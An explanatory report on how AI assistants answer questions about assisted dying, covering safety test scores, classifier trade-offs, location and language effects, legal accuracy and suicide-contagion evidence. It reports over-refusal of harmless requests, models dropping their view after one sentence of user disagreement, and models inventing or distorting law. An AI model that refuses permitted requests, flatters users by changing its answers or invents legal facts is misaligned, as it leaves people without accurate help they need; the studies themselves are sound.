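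The study tested models from 2024, and its task was slightly different from what an assistant needs to do here. The clinicians rated questions rather than the people asking them, so "How do I apply for MAID?" would get the same rating whether it came from the woman in Toronto or from someone who had just lost their job. The chatbots also saw each question without any earlier conversation.

Anthropic's December 2025 results come from three tests of Claude, all run without the system prompt that normally guides it. The first used single messages that the company wrote and sorted into clearly concerning, harmless and ambiguous. The second used longer conversations. In the third, newer Claude models took over partway through real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly.

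| Model | Appropriate reply to one message with clear risk | Refusal of a harmless request | Appropriate handling of a long conversation | Appropriate continuation of an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 0% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.075% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 0.075% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | 0% | Not given | Not given |

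The Toronto woman's message would more likely count as ambiguous than harmless. Anthropic's example of a harmless request is one about suicide-prevention research, which contains no hint that the user wants to die. The company published no separate score for ambiguous messages, so the refusal rates don't show how often a message like hers would be refused.

The scores for long conversations are lower and harder to interpret. Anthropic counted both over-refusing and over-sharing as failures, so the 14% of scenarios that Opus 4.5 handled inappropriately could include cases where it refused patients unnecessarily, cases where it told people in danger too much, or both. For assisted dying, those errors need separate scores. The figures are Anthropic's assessment of its own products in late 2025, and it has released newer models since.

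In another test relevant to long conversations, Anthropic gave its models older exchanges in which Claude might have been too agreeable and checked whether they changed course. Opus 4.5 did so only 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic thinks most of the difference comes from a trade-off between warmth and willingness to disagree. The exchanges were not specifically about suicide, but a user who keeps insisting that their decision is calm and final puts the same kind of pressure to agree on a model.

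### What a flag would mean

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 people who ask how to apply for an assisted death are in crisis. A classifier that catches 90% of the crises and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would correctly flag 45 people, miss 5, and wrongly flag 95. All of these numbers are invented.

Only 45 of the 140 flagged people, or 32%, are in crisis. In general, if *p* is the share of askers in crisis, *s* the share of crises that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is in crisis is:

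*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured for questions about assisted dying and which surely varies with the wording of the message. The same classifier would perform as follows on three different groups of 1,000:

| Share in crisis | Right flags | Wrong flags | Misses | Chance that a flagged person is in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
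| 1% | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |

Messages that mention ALS and a city and use the word "apply" might resemble the top row, and messages that begin "I'm tired of living" might resemble the bottom row. A developer that responded to every flag in the same way would treat flags that are mostly wrong like flags that are mostly right.

The example also weakens the argument for referring everyone. Under the assumptions used for the prevention view, each full answer to a person in crisis did as much expected harm as 100 needless referrals, and referring everyone did 950 units of harm. If the assistant refers only the people the classifier flags, it makes 95 needless referrals and gives 5 people in crisis a full answer, for a total of 595 units. An imperfect classifier therefore does less expected harm than referring everyone, even with numbers chosen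 to favour referring everyone.

The margin is not large. If the classifier caught only 80% of crises, it would miss 10 people, the total would rise to 1,095, and referring everyone would again be the better policy. The two policies break even at a catch rate of about 83%. Much of the dispute between the prevention view and its critics therefore depends on the catch rate, which researchers could measure, and on the size of the harms on either side.

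Asking flagged users whether they are thinking of suicide is good practice, but a "no" is weak evidence that the flag was wrong. If half of the 45 flagged users in crisis denied it and the assistant then gave them the full answer, around 27 people in crisis would receive that answer, including the 5 the classifier missed. With errors weighted as before, that is worse than referring everybody. The assumption that half would deny it may be too pessimistic, since it is based on a study of people who later died by suicide, and being asked may also help some users in crisis. Even so, supporters of equal information who would resume the explanation once a user denies being suicidal are relying on that denial more than the evidence justifies.

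A banner beside the answer would do almost no harm to the 95 people flagged by mistake, but the 45 in crisis would still see the application steps.

### A test built for assisted dying

Neither McBain's team nor Anthropic designed its tests around assisted dying. Researchers could design one that starts from the five cases, writing many versions of each message and changing one detail at a time. The woman in Toronto might leave out her diagnosis, or add that she hasn't slept for a week. The man in Texas might mention that his wife has just left. If the model changed its answer when the woman left out her diagnosis but not when she mentioned the sleepless week, it would be reacting to the wrong detail.

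The raters should include suicide-prevention clinicians, MAID assessors and disabled people, because these groups would probably disagree about some of the messages. Averaging their ratings would hide that. When they disagree, the test should record the disagreement instead of marking one answer as correct, and check whether the model responds with suitable care. It should also let raters label a message as both a considered request and a sign of danger, as the Utrecht user's message may be.

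Some test conversations would need to run for weeks. A user might ask a calm question about eligibility on Monday and write something much bleaker on Thursday, or reword a refused question until it sounds like a patient's. The test would separately score missed crises, needless refusals, and replies that gave the right facts in the wrong way, such as a cheerful list of application steps for someone who had just described being alone.

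All of this would still measure agreement with people who had read the same text, who might also be wrong. Researchers could go further by repeating part of the Oregon study. They could ask people who contact an assisted-dying organisation to type the question they would put to a chatbot, then have a clinician who hasn't seen the message interview them. Comparing the messages with the interviews would show how much of a person's state of mind the text reveals. The study would be hard to run safely because some participants would need immediate help. It would also leave out people in crisis who never contact such an organisation, but researchers could recruit them through crisis services.

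### Nitschke's avatar

Philip Nitschke, an Australian campaigner who has designed a device for assisted dying, has proposed that a talking AI avatar replace the psychiatrist in deciding whether somebody has the capacity to end their life. According to the Hungarian outlet Mandiner, citing his interview with Euronews, the person would discuss whatever the avatar raised. If it judged them capable, the device would become available for 24 hours, after which they would have to repeat the test. For now, he hopes to run the avatar's assessments alongside psychiatrists' reviews.

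He argues that psychiatrists are inconsistent and bring their own prejudices to the decision. The surveys of Oregon and forensic psychiatrists partly support this, since they found both low confidence and sharp disagreement. But if experts disagree about who has capacity, developers also lack an agreed set of right answers for training or testing an avatar to replace them, so the avatar could give the same wrong answer about a patient every time.

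Nitschke acknowledges that he hasn't found a psychiatrist who supports the idea. Critics warn that such a system could mistake a passing emotion for consent. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, argues that AI is never neutral because people build it and it typically relies on past data. She fears that opaque decisions would reduce people's autonomy and entrench existing inequalities. Disabled people would have particular reason to worry if past assessors had too readily agreed that their lives weren't worth living.

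The 24-hour window limits how old a finding of capacity can be, which is sensible because capacity can change. But it doesn't test whether the wish to die lasts, and a person could be found to have capacity on the worst day of their life. Oregon's ordinary waiting period is 15 days, and Dutch psychiatric patients often wait for years.

Swiss law would also be an obstacle. After the device's only use in Switzerland, in September 2024, the authorities said it didn't comply with the law, and police opened a criminal investigation.

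An assistant that decides whether to explain how to apply for assisted dying is also judging a person's state of mind from a conversation, so Müller's objections apply to it in a weaker form. Nobody would be left to correct a mistake by Nitschke's avatar, but if an assistant wrongly takes the user who is tired of living for a patient and explains how MAID works in Canada, two clinicians must still assess that person before anyone can lawfully help them die.

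## Can an assistant know which law applies and state it correctly?

Even when an assistant correctly judges that a message is a considered request, it might describe the wrong country's law, or the right country's law as it stood two years ago. The risk of these mistakes differs among the three views. Under the prevention view, the assistant tells users little about the law, so it has little to get wrong. If the answer follows local law, a wrong guess about the user's location can determine whether they get an answer at all. A conditional answer doesn't depend on a guess, but it includes more legal information, any of which may be out of date.

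### Signals of place

A chatbot product usually has several clues to where a user is, and all of them can mislead.

| Signal | What it indicates | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| IP address, which identifies an internet connection | Where the connection appears to be | Travel, virtual private networks (VPNs), and employers or phone companies that route traffic through another city |
| Account country | Where the user signed up or pays | People emigrate and keep the account, or share a relative's |
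| Language | What the user reads and writes | Most major languages cross borders, and migrants keep their own |
| Stated location | What the user has typed | The user may name a destination instead of a home, or lie |
| Memory of earlier chats | Where the user once said they were | The user may have moved, or may have been on holiday |

An IP address usually gives the right country but is less reliable for the state or province. This matters in North America because some US states allow assisted dying while neighboring states don't, and Canadian provinces differ over advance requests.

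Language is the weakest clue to the user's country. A question in Dutch could come from the Netherlands or Belgium, which both allow euthanasia but under different statutes. A question in German could come from Switzerland, Germany or Austria, which all have different rules on assisted suicide. Knowing that a question is in English barely narrows down the country.

What users say about where they live is probably the best evidence of their location, because few have a reason to lie about it. Location gating would make this evidence less reliable, because once people in Manchester learned that the assistant explains more to users in Zürich, some would say they lived there.

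The model also receives only the text that the product gives it, so a company's servers may record a user's IP address without passing any location to the model. When another business builds an app on the model, requests typically come from that business's servers, so the IP address shows its data centre's location, not the user's. An Ontario hospital could solve this by stating in the system prompt that every user is an Ontario patient, but the maker of a general-purpose app may have no such fact to pass on. A model running on someone's own computer has only the conversation, unless the user has connected it to another source of information.

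### Where the user is, lives and would go

Even a perfect location signal would leave part of the problem unsolved, because different rules depend on different places.

| Rule | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Eligibility in Canada | Public health coverage, which usually follows residence |
| Membership of Exit in Switzerland | Swiss citizenship or residence |
| Eligibility in Oregon | Finding two doctors there, wherever the patient lives |
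| Eligibility in most Australian states | Generally a year's residence |
| The criminal ban in England and Wales | What a helper does there |
| The criminal ban in Hungary | What a helper does, even for a death abroad |

Suppose the woman in Toronto asks her question while visiting Florida, where assisting a suicide is a crime. She still has her Ontario health coverage and could apply for MAID when she gets home, but an assistant that relied on her IP address would refuse to explain how. It would also give the full application steps to a Floridian on holiday in Toronto, who couldn't use them.

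The person asking may not be the patient. A daughter in Manchester who asks how her father in Toronto can apply for an assisted death needs Canadian law, and an assistant that restricted its answer based on her location would withhold it. Nationality occasionally matters too. A Swiss citizen in Manchester with Parkinson's disease could apply to the Swiss association Exit, while a British neighbour with the same illness would need an association that accepts foreigners.

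Supporters of following local law mostly mean the law where somebody lives, since a society's laws are made for the people settled in it. But an IP address doesn't show where the user lives. The assistant could ask, "Where do you live, and where would you want this to happen?" An honest answer would clear up most of these examples, but the question would be a poor first reply to the user who is tired of living.

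### What gating gets wrong

A hypothetical example shows how location errors add up. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to apply for an assisted death, 300 in places that permit it and 700 in places that don't. The product correctly identifies which kind of place they are in for 95% of each group.

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| People asking | 300 | 700 |
| Placed correctly | 285 | 665 |
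| Placed wrongly | 15 | 35 |

Gating would wrongly refuse the 15 and wrongly give the 35 the procedural answer. For *n* people, a share *q* of them in permissive places and a location accuracy of *a*, the two errors are:

- wrong refusals: *n* × *q* × (1 − *a*)
- procedural answers given where the developer meant to withhold them: *n* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*)

If accuracy fell to 80%, which could happen when the product has to tell neighbouring states apart, the two error counts would rise to 60 and 140.

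These totals leave out a less visible mistake. If the product places a Canadian in the Netherlands, the example counts that as a success because both countries allow assisted dying. But she would read about Dutch due-care criteria when she needed to know about Canada's Track 1.

The errors also wouldn't be random. A traveller ends up among the 15 by accident, but some of the 35 would have deliberately used a VPN, and a better location database wouldn't keep them out. Location doesn't show who is in danger either. Under gating, a suicidal person in Toronto gets the full answer even when the product locates them correctly.

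A conditional answer makes neither error, because it doesn't sort people by place. A supporter of following local law could object to that way of counting, because the conditional answer gives procedural information to all 700 people in places that ban assisted dying, while gating gives it to only 35. The example can't settle which policy is right, but it shows that gating would fail some of the people it is supposed to serve, and that its supporters have to think the 665 refusals in places with a ban justify this.

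The conditional answer is also longer. For the man in Manchester it adds only a few sentences, because only Swiss and English law matter to him. "How do I get MAID?" is harder to answer when the user gives no location, since the initials could refer to the law in Canada or in about a dozen American jurisdictions. The assistant could summarise the American laws together, since most resemble Oregon's except that Oregon's is open to non-residents, and then ask where the user lives before going into detail. That would help somebody with advanced ALS, who may find it tiring to scroll or type, more than a survey of every statute.

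### The language of the question

An assistant's answer may depend on the language of the question. Hirose and Uchida (2025), in *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models*, put 436 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two 2024 models that their makers have since replaced. They asked each question ten times each in Japanese, English, Spanish and French, with an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No". They scored a yes as 1, a no as −1 and a neutral reply as 0, so the averages can range from −1 (always no) to 1 (always yes).

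| Question | Model | Japanese | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the law punish assisted suicide? | GPT-4o mini | 1 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Should euthanasia be introduced? | GPT-4o mini | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Is it better to stop someone who says they want to die? | Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

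Both models always favoured punishing assisted suicide in Japanese, but nearly always opposed punishing it in the other three languages. Japanese didn't make the models stricter on every question, since GPT-4o mini mostly supported introducing euthanasia in that language as well. The two positions are compatible. Dutch law, for example, combines them by allowing only doctors to help.

Translation may explain part of the gap, as Hirose and Uchida warn. The usual Japanese term for assisting a suicide is also the everyday name of a crime, so the Japanese question may have sounded like asking whether a crime should be a crime. GPT-4o mini also tended to answer yes in Japanese, sometimes to both items in a contradictory pair. Gemini usually answered no, so its ten Japanese yeses are harder to dismiss as a tendency to answer yes.

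In a second round of the experiment, the researchers repeated each question but added a sentence in which the user took the opposite view from the model. In English, GPT-4o mini went from always supporting the introduction of euthanasia to always opposing it. In Japanese, Gemini's position on punishing assisted suicide went from 1 to −0.8. One sentence of opinion from the user could change an answer about as much as switching languages did. Telling any of the models that euthanasia is plainly right, or plainly murder, might therefore change its account of the debate, whatever the language.

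These were opinions on policy that the models were forced to give, and none of the five users is asking for one. It matters more to them whether the assistant states different facts in different languages, or refuses more often in some languages than in others. Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on both in *CIVICS*. They collected 699 statements on contested subjects, mostly from governments, campaign groups and news agencies, in five languages and from nine national settings, and asked five open-weight chat models whether each statement was true. The models refused more often when a statement was in English, including English translations, than when it was in its original language.

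The subjects included surrogacy but not euthanasia. Surrogacy is a reasonable comparison because some countries regulate it, others ban it and people travel for it. One statement was that a surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth. Cohere's Command R called this true and gave the United Kingdom as a typical example. Mistral 7B answered that it was "not universally true" because the rule depends on the jurisdiction. Pistilli and colleagues describe such differences as models defaulting to different jurisdictions. Neither model had been told which country the statement was about, and Mistral's reply is close to a conditional answer. Newer models have replaced all five models tested.

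### Whose views a model reflects

Some researchers have compared models with public opinion instead of law. They usually use the World Values Survey, which asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they considered 19 kinds of conduct, including euthanasia, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, rescaled the answers to between −1 and 1. They then compared the probability a model assigned to sentences such as "In Canada euthanasia is always justifiable" with the probability it assigned to the same sentences ending in "never justifiable".

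Attitudes to euthanasia differed far more between countries in the survey (variance 0.126) than in the models' answers (0.006 to 0.031). A typical country was about 0.35 from the average in the survey, but only 0.08 to 0.18 from it in the models' answers. Such a model would describe Dutch and Nigerian attitudes as much more alike than they are.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The models, which included GPT-2 and a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, were tiny and old even in 2025. Their scores come from word probabilities, which are only loosely comparable with survey answers. Mohammadi and colleagues' *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) also averages the survey's answers by country, and so loses the disagreement within each one. It counts "don't know" as 0 on a scale that begins at 1, so a country where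 many people declined to answer looks more opposed to euthanasia than it is. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) uses the same 19 questions but treats missing answers as the midpoint, which pulls countries towards neutrality.

Naming the country in the prompt can move a model's default answers towards local opinion, but the effect depends on the model. Pistilli and colleagues cite earlier work in which naming the country did this more than switching to the local language. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave open-weight models a 36-item moral questionnaire and told them to answer as people from 19 cultures. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers differed significantly by culture on 34 items, while Mistral 7B's differed on only two. The models matched Japanese answers particularly badly. These models have also been superseded, and the questionnaire covers general moral attitudes, not euthanasia.

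The best recent evidence comes from a European study, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which compared the answers of ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries on questions about values and opinions. The models were asked every question 20 times, always in English and without mention of a country, so their answers amount to default views. These were closest to Swedish opinion and furthest from Bulgarian. Depending on the model, a person's country alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation in how well the model matched them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but the tested models are far closer to current products than GPT-2 is.

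Wightman and colleagues left eight questions out of their main analysis because at least one model never gave a usable answer. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions. Their results may therefore be least informative about controversial topics such as assisted dying.

This matters most to people who want everyone to get the same answer. Two users can receive identical facts about Swiss law in a tone that seems neutral to the one in Stockholm but permissive to the one in Sofia. Still, public opinion is a poor guide to law. Polls have long found majority support in Britain for the change that MPs rejected in September, so a model that matched British opinion perfectly could still give the man in Manchester false information about what his wife may legally do.

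### Tests on law that varies by place

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know the law better in some places than in others. They took 100 real problems from a legal advice forum, on housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic, and removed anything that gave away the original location. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked for the relevant law with an exact reference. Two qualified lawyers looked up the references in the 900 answers and checked whether the answers summarised the law correctly.

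The rate of invented or distorted law varied significantly by city. In one answer about a defendant in Sydney who flees before a court date, the model cited a real section of a statute, but that section was about offenders challenging the loss of parole. A worried relative could not easily have noticed the mistake. The models date from late 2024 and have been replaced, and none of the legal problems they were given concerned assisted dying. But all three cities are rich and English-speaking, and the researchers suspect that the differences would be larger for places where people write in languages with less text online.

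American states are a stricter test, because one question can have fifty answers. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) introduced LaborBench, which checks models against a government survey of state unemployment-insurance law. It compares models working from memory with models that first retrieve the relevant statutes (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that STARA, a specialised retrieval system, reached 83% accuracy on LaborBench, 14% better than the best model in the earlier paper.

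Unemployment insurance is more complicated than who qualifies for assisted dying in Oregon, so a good assistant might well do better than 83% on the Oregon question. If it still scored 83% and its errors were independent, the man in Manchester, who needs both Swiss and English law, would get a fully correct answer only about 69% of the time. For someone who needs one country's law, an assistant that guessed the place correctly 95% of the time and then stated the law correctly 83% of the time would succeed in about 79% of cases. A conditional answer would succeed in 83%, provided that the reader could find the sentence that applied to them, and a mistake in it about a country they will never visit would do them little harm.

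*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that when people ask legal questions without a lawyer, models are likely to invent law if the question leaves out important facts and they answer anyway. The paper considers it most worrying, and probably most common, for a model to accept a user's mistaken legal premise and build on it. The man in Texas might ask how long he has to live in Oregon before he can apply for help with his chronic pain. His question wrongly assumes that Oregon has a residency requirement and that chronic pain qualifies him. An assistant that answered only "There is no minimum" would be correct, but he could still travel to Oregon for help he can't get.

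### New statutes and old training data

A model is trained on text collected up to a cut-off date. Its developer usually releases it some months later, and people may then use it for a year or more. Unless it can look things up, the model has no information about anything that happened after the cut-off.

The Illinois assisted dying act became law in December 2025 and was due to take effect in September 2026. Suppose a woman in Chicago with terminal cancer asks about it in December 2026. A model whose training data ended in mid-2025 would tell her that Illinois doesn't allow assisted dying. One whose data ended in January 2026 might tell her that the act hasn't taken effect yet, unless the system prompt gave the current date and the model drew the right conclusion from it. Even a model with newer data was probably trained on many more pages describing the old law than the new one, so it can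 still give the old position.

If she believed any of these answers, she might give up, or spend some of her last months arranging to see doctors in Oregon. An outdated answer can also be falsely reassuring. If a model's information ended with the House of Commons backing an assisted dying bill in June 2025, its answer might lead the wife of the man in Manchester to think her legal risk was about to end.

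Curran and colleagues put each question to a model ten times and found that the more often it repeated an answer, the less likely that answer was to contain invented law. A developer could use the same check and send users to an official page when the answers vary. This wouldn't help the woman in Chicago much, because a model trained before the act was signed could answer all ten times that Illinois has no such law.

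### What web search repairs

An assistant can use search to find laws passed after its training cut-off date. If it looks up Illinois law before replying and finds the statute or the state health department's page, it can describe an act that is missing from its training data.

An assistant that can search the web may still get the law wrong. It may not search at all, because it has no sign that what it learned is out of date. It may find an outdated page from a law firm, or a campaign group's page that describes the law the group wants. A search for the English vote could bring up both the June 2025 result and the September 2026 one, and the assistant would have to notice which came later. Curran and colleagues also cite research showing that even legal research tools built on retrieval produce invented law.

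An early comparison suggests that access to the web doesn't guarantee better answers. *Assessing the Accuracy of Information on Medication Abortion* (Mediboina, Badam and Chodavarapu, 2024) compared how ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard answered 14 questions in October 2023. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, while Bard could use the live internet. Each averaged about 5.3 out of 6 for accuracy on the questions it answered. When explaining how to take the medication, both gave advice that professional guidance no longer recommended. Bard also refused five questions at first, and refused two of those every time they were asked. The questions were medical, the sample was small and both products are long gone, so the results don't show how well assistants with search perform now.

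In Britain, adding search to a chatbot can also bring it under the Online Safety Act. A developer who leaves search out to avoid the Act could end up with a less accurate chatbot.

Developers could also give the assistant a checked directory of assisted dying laws, similar to ThroughLine's list of helplines, so that it relies less on memory or open search. The directory would need detailed entries for only a few dozen places. Lawyers could record who qualifies, whom to contact, what a helper risks and when they last checked, and the assistant could include that date in its answer. Someone would have to update the entry for Canada as soon as Bill C-41 passed or failed.

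## Do answers move people towards death, and who may raise the subject?

An assistant can describe the law correctly and still leave someone more likely to die. It might teach the user a means of ending their life, tell them about a lawful service they hadn't known they could apply to, or suggest that death is a fitting response to their situation. These can happen separately. The woman in Toronto can get the phone number of Ontario's care coordination service without learning any means, and a chatbot can suggest death without giving the user any facts. Evidence about the effect of learning a means therefore doesn't establish what happens when someone learns about a service or receives a suggestion, though supporters of the prevention view tend to treat all three as one danger.

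### Media coverage of suicide

News stories about suicide often combine details of the means with a hint that death solved the person's problems. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, BMJ, 2020) pooled studies that compared suicides before and after reports of real deaths, over periods of up to two months. Samaritans bases the percentages it gives to journalists on this paper. The paper expresses the change in suicides as a rate ratio, where 1 means no change.

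| Coverage | Deaths counted | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method reported | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 |
| Suicide in general, for each extra report | All suicides | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 |

The ratio of 1.30 supports the rule, which all three views accept, that an assistant should never describe methods. It doesn't show how many extra people died, because some may have switched to the reported method from another. The ratio of 1.13 is better evidence of suggestion, since it covers deaths by any method. General reporting had no detectable effect. The results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that journals had published too few null findings. Other events could also have contributed to a rise after a celebrity's death. None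 of this research tested what happens when people read about how to apply for an assisted death.

Stories of hope and recovery can have the opposite effect. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) describes growing evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts, particularly when the person telling the story lived through it. Trials in this field generally measure thoughts soon after people read or watch something, because suicide is too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect a change in deaths. The finding gives an assistant a reason to tell the user who is tired of living that many people come through a suicidal crisis. The finding is less useful for answering the woman in Toronto, who won't recover from ALS.

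### Does legal assisted dying change other suicides?

When a country legalises assisted dying, anyone there can learn that a lawful service exists. Comparing suicide rates before and after legalisation is therefore the nearest thing to a test of how that knowledge affects people, though a new law also changes what doctors may do and what newspapers write about.

Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in 1995 that legalisation could prevent some suicides. *Conventional and assisted suicide in Switzerland* describes the clinical form of the claim, in which a seriously ill person dies by suicide because no assisted death is available. Girma and Paton (2022), in *Is assisted suicide a substitute for unassisted suicide?*, set out Posner's reasoning as a small model. Suppose a woman has just been diagnosed with a degenerative illness, and fears that by the time life becomes unbearable she will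 be too disabled to end it without help. Let *h* be the chance that the diagnosis is right. If it is, she expects a future worth *B* to her, which is negative. If it is wrong, she expects one worth *G*, which is positive. Suicide has a cost *c*, which includes pain and moral objections. She ends her life early if:

- no assisted suicide will be available: *h* × *B* + (1 − *h*) × *G* < −*c*
- assisted suicide will be available later, at the same cost: −*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *G* < −*c*

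When assisted suicide is available, the condition simplifies to *G* < −*c*, which can't be true if *G* and *c* are both positive, so she always does better by waiting. If the illness turns out to be milder than she feared, she may never want to die. This result depends on her knowing that assisted suicide is available, so an assistant that refused to tell her about the law would withhold the reassurance that is supposed to keep her alive.

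The model assumes that she weighs her options calmly, which someone with severe depression may be unable to do. Girma and Paton also show that the prediction for total deaths becomes uncertain if an assisted death is easier to go through with than suicide, because some people who would never have ended their lives alone may then choose an assisted death. Publicity about the law might also weaken the general taboo against suicide.

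Jones and Paton (2015), in *How Does Legalization of Physician-Assisted Suicide Affect Rates of Suicide?*, compared American states between 1990 and 2013, a period in which Oregon, Washington, Montana and Vermont legalised or decriminalised physician-assisted suicide. Legalisation was associated with a 6.3% rise in total suicides (95% confidence interval 2.7% to 9.9%) and a 14.5% rise among people over 65, after controlling for economic factors and each state's own trend.

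"Total" here includes assisted deaths, so the total would rise even if the law changed no one else's behaviour. The finding counts against Posner's more hopeful prediction that total deaths would fall, but it isn't evidence of contagion. The relevant figure for contagion is unassisted suicides, which rose by 4.4% in an analysis without state trends. That rise was no longer statistically significant once Jones and Paton included those trends.

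Two Canadian critics, Lowe and Downie, concluded in *Does Legalization of Medical Assistance in Dying Affect Rates of Non-Assisted Suicide?* (2017) that the data didn't support Jones and Paton's interpretations, and warned against using them in court or law reform. They also claimed that unassisted suicide in Europe had stayed constant or fallen after legalisation. Jones replied that the European figures look less reassuring when compared with those of neighbouring countries without such laws, according to an abstract in Living and Dying Well's *Euthanasia, Assisted Suicide, and Suicide Rates in Europe*. Downie has long argued for legal assisted dying, while Jones directed the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, which opposed it. Living and Dying Well is a British group critical of such laws.

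Girma and Paton later extended the American data to 2019, by which time ten jurisdictions had legalised or decriminalised assisted suicide. They estimated the effect for each year after legalisation, grouping seven years or more into one category. The table shows the sum of those yearly effects, in deaths per 100,000 people.

| Estimate | Total suicides | Unassisted suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.7 | 6.3 |
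| Everyone, allowing for each state's own trend | 6.4 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Under 35 | 2.6 (not significant) | 3.0 (not significant at 5%) |
| 35 to 64 | 20.1 | 13.7 |
| Over 64 | 59.7 | −0.9 (not significant) |

Spread over the eight periods, the 17.7 comes to about two extra deaths per 100,000 people a year, a rise of about 18%, and the 6.3 to roughly 0.8 a year. If assisted deaths were replacing other suicides, unassisted suicides should have fallen most among older people, who account for most assisted deaths, but the estimate for them is close to zero. The rise among people aged 35 to 64 might reflect contagion. It might also reflect something else happening in those states, since the overall rise disappears when the model includes a separate trend for each state. But that adjustment can also remove part of a real effect that builds up slowly.

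Girma and Paton found that legalisation had no significant overall effect on births or deaths from injury, two outcomes it shouldn't affect. They also used a synthetic control analysis, which compares each state with a weighted mix of states that never legalised, and again found more total suicides and weaker signs of a rise in unassisted ones. But they found that suicide trends in the two groups of states had already differed before legalisation. Those differences were small compared with the later ones, but they make it harder to attribute all of the later differences to the law.

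Doherty, Axe and Jones (2022), in *Investigating the relationship between euthanasia and/or assisted suicide*, searched for every peer-reviewed study in English and found only six that met their criteria. None found an overall fall in unassisted suicide linked to legalisation. Most of the increases they reported were not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for social and economic factors. The studies' methods differed too much for their results to be combined into one estimate. One of the three studies the reviewers rated as high quality was Jones's own 2015 paper.

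Some of this evidence can establish little, as two of the six studies show. In Oregon, unassisted suicide rose by 56.4% among women over 65 between 1998 and 2018 but fell by 10.9% among men of the same age, and the study did not adjust for social or economic change. In *The impact of assisted dying on suicidality*, Nanner found no change in Belgium after its 2002 law. A related journal article, which Doherty and colleagues reviewed, estimated the change at 0.73 more suicides per 100,000, but the confidence interval ran from 5.7 fewer to 7.2 more, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

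Newer evidence is no more consistent. Living and Dying Well's *Unassisted Suicides Increase in Victoria, Australia, After Assisted Dying is Legalised* reports that suicides among Victorians over 65 rose from 102 in 2018 to 156 in 2022, a larger increase than in New South Wales, which did not yet have a working scheme. This is hard to reconcile with the pre-legalisation claim that the law would prevent about 50 suicides a year. But the numbers are small, the elderly population was growing, and Victoria had some of the world's longest pandemic lockdowns in those years.

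The largest recent American study, Sutton and Kious's *Associations Between the Legalization and Implementation of Medical Aid in Dying*, analysed 927,929 suicides between 1995 and 2021. States that legalised assisted dying had higher suicide rates to begin with (1.78 a month against 1.46, in the study's units). After allowing for geography and social factors, Sutton and Kious found no significant change in the rate when a state passed its law (p = 0.33) or when the law took effect (p = 0.63). These results don't rule out a small rise.

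Supporters of equal information therefore can't claim that knowing about a lawful service prevents suicides across a population, nor can supporters of the prevention view claim that it causes them. Supporters of the prevention view also shouldn't use research on celebrity deaths in place of the missing evidence. Doherty and colleagues are sympathetic to the worry about contagion, but they write that researchers must establish any contagion from assisted dying independently.

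### People who don't use an approval

Individual cases, such as the Oregon patients who obtain the medication but never take it, support Posner's idea better than population figures do. Health Canada recorded requests from 22,535 people in 2024, and 692 of them withdrew their requests, but the total doesn't show how many had already been approved or why they changed their minds.

A Belgian study followed 100 consecutive psychiatric patients who asked for euthanasia. Eight got approval and then withdrew, saying that knowing they had the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. Doherty and colleagues object to presenting this as a success. By the end of the study, 35 of the 100 had died by euthanasia, six by suicide, one under palliative sedation and one of anorexia. The objection is fair, but without a similar group of patients who had no access to euthanasia, the study can't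 show whether having the option increased or reduced deaths.

The eight patients were reassured because their requests had been approved, and a chatbot can't approve a request. An accurate account of the law might give the woman in Toronto a little of the same comfort, since she has a good chance of qualifying. The 27-year-old in Utrecht would be unwise to take comfort from it, because most requests on psychiatric grounds are refused, and a model that described only the criteria could raise false hopes.

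### What a refusal costs

There is very little direct evidence about people who ask a chatbot about assisted dying and are refused an answer. The claim that refusing does harm rests mostly on evidence from related subjects.

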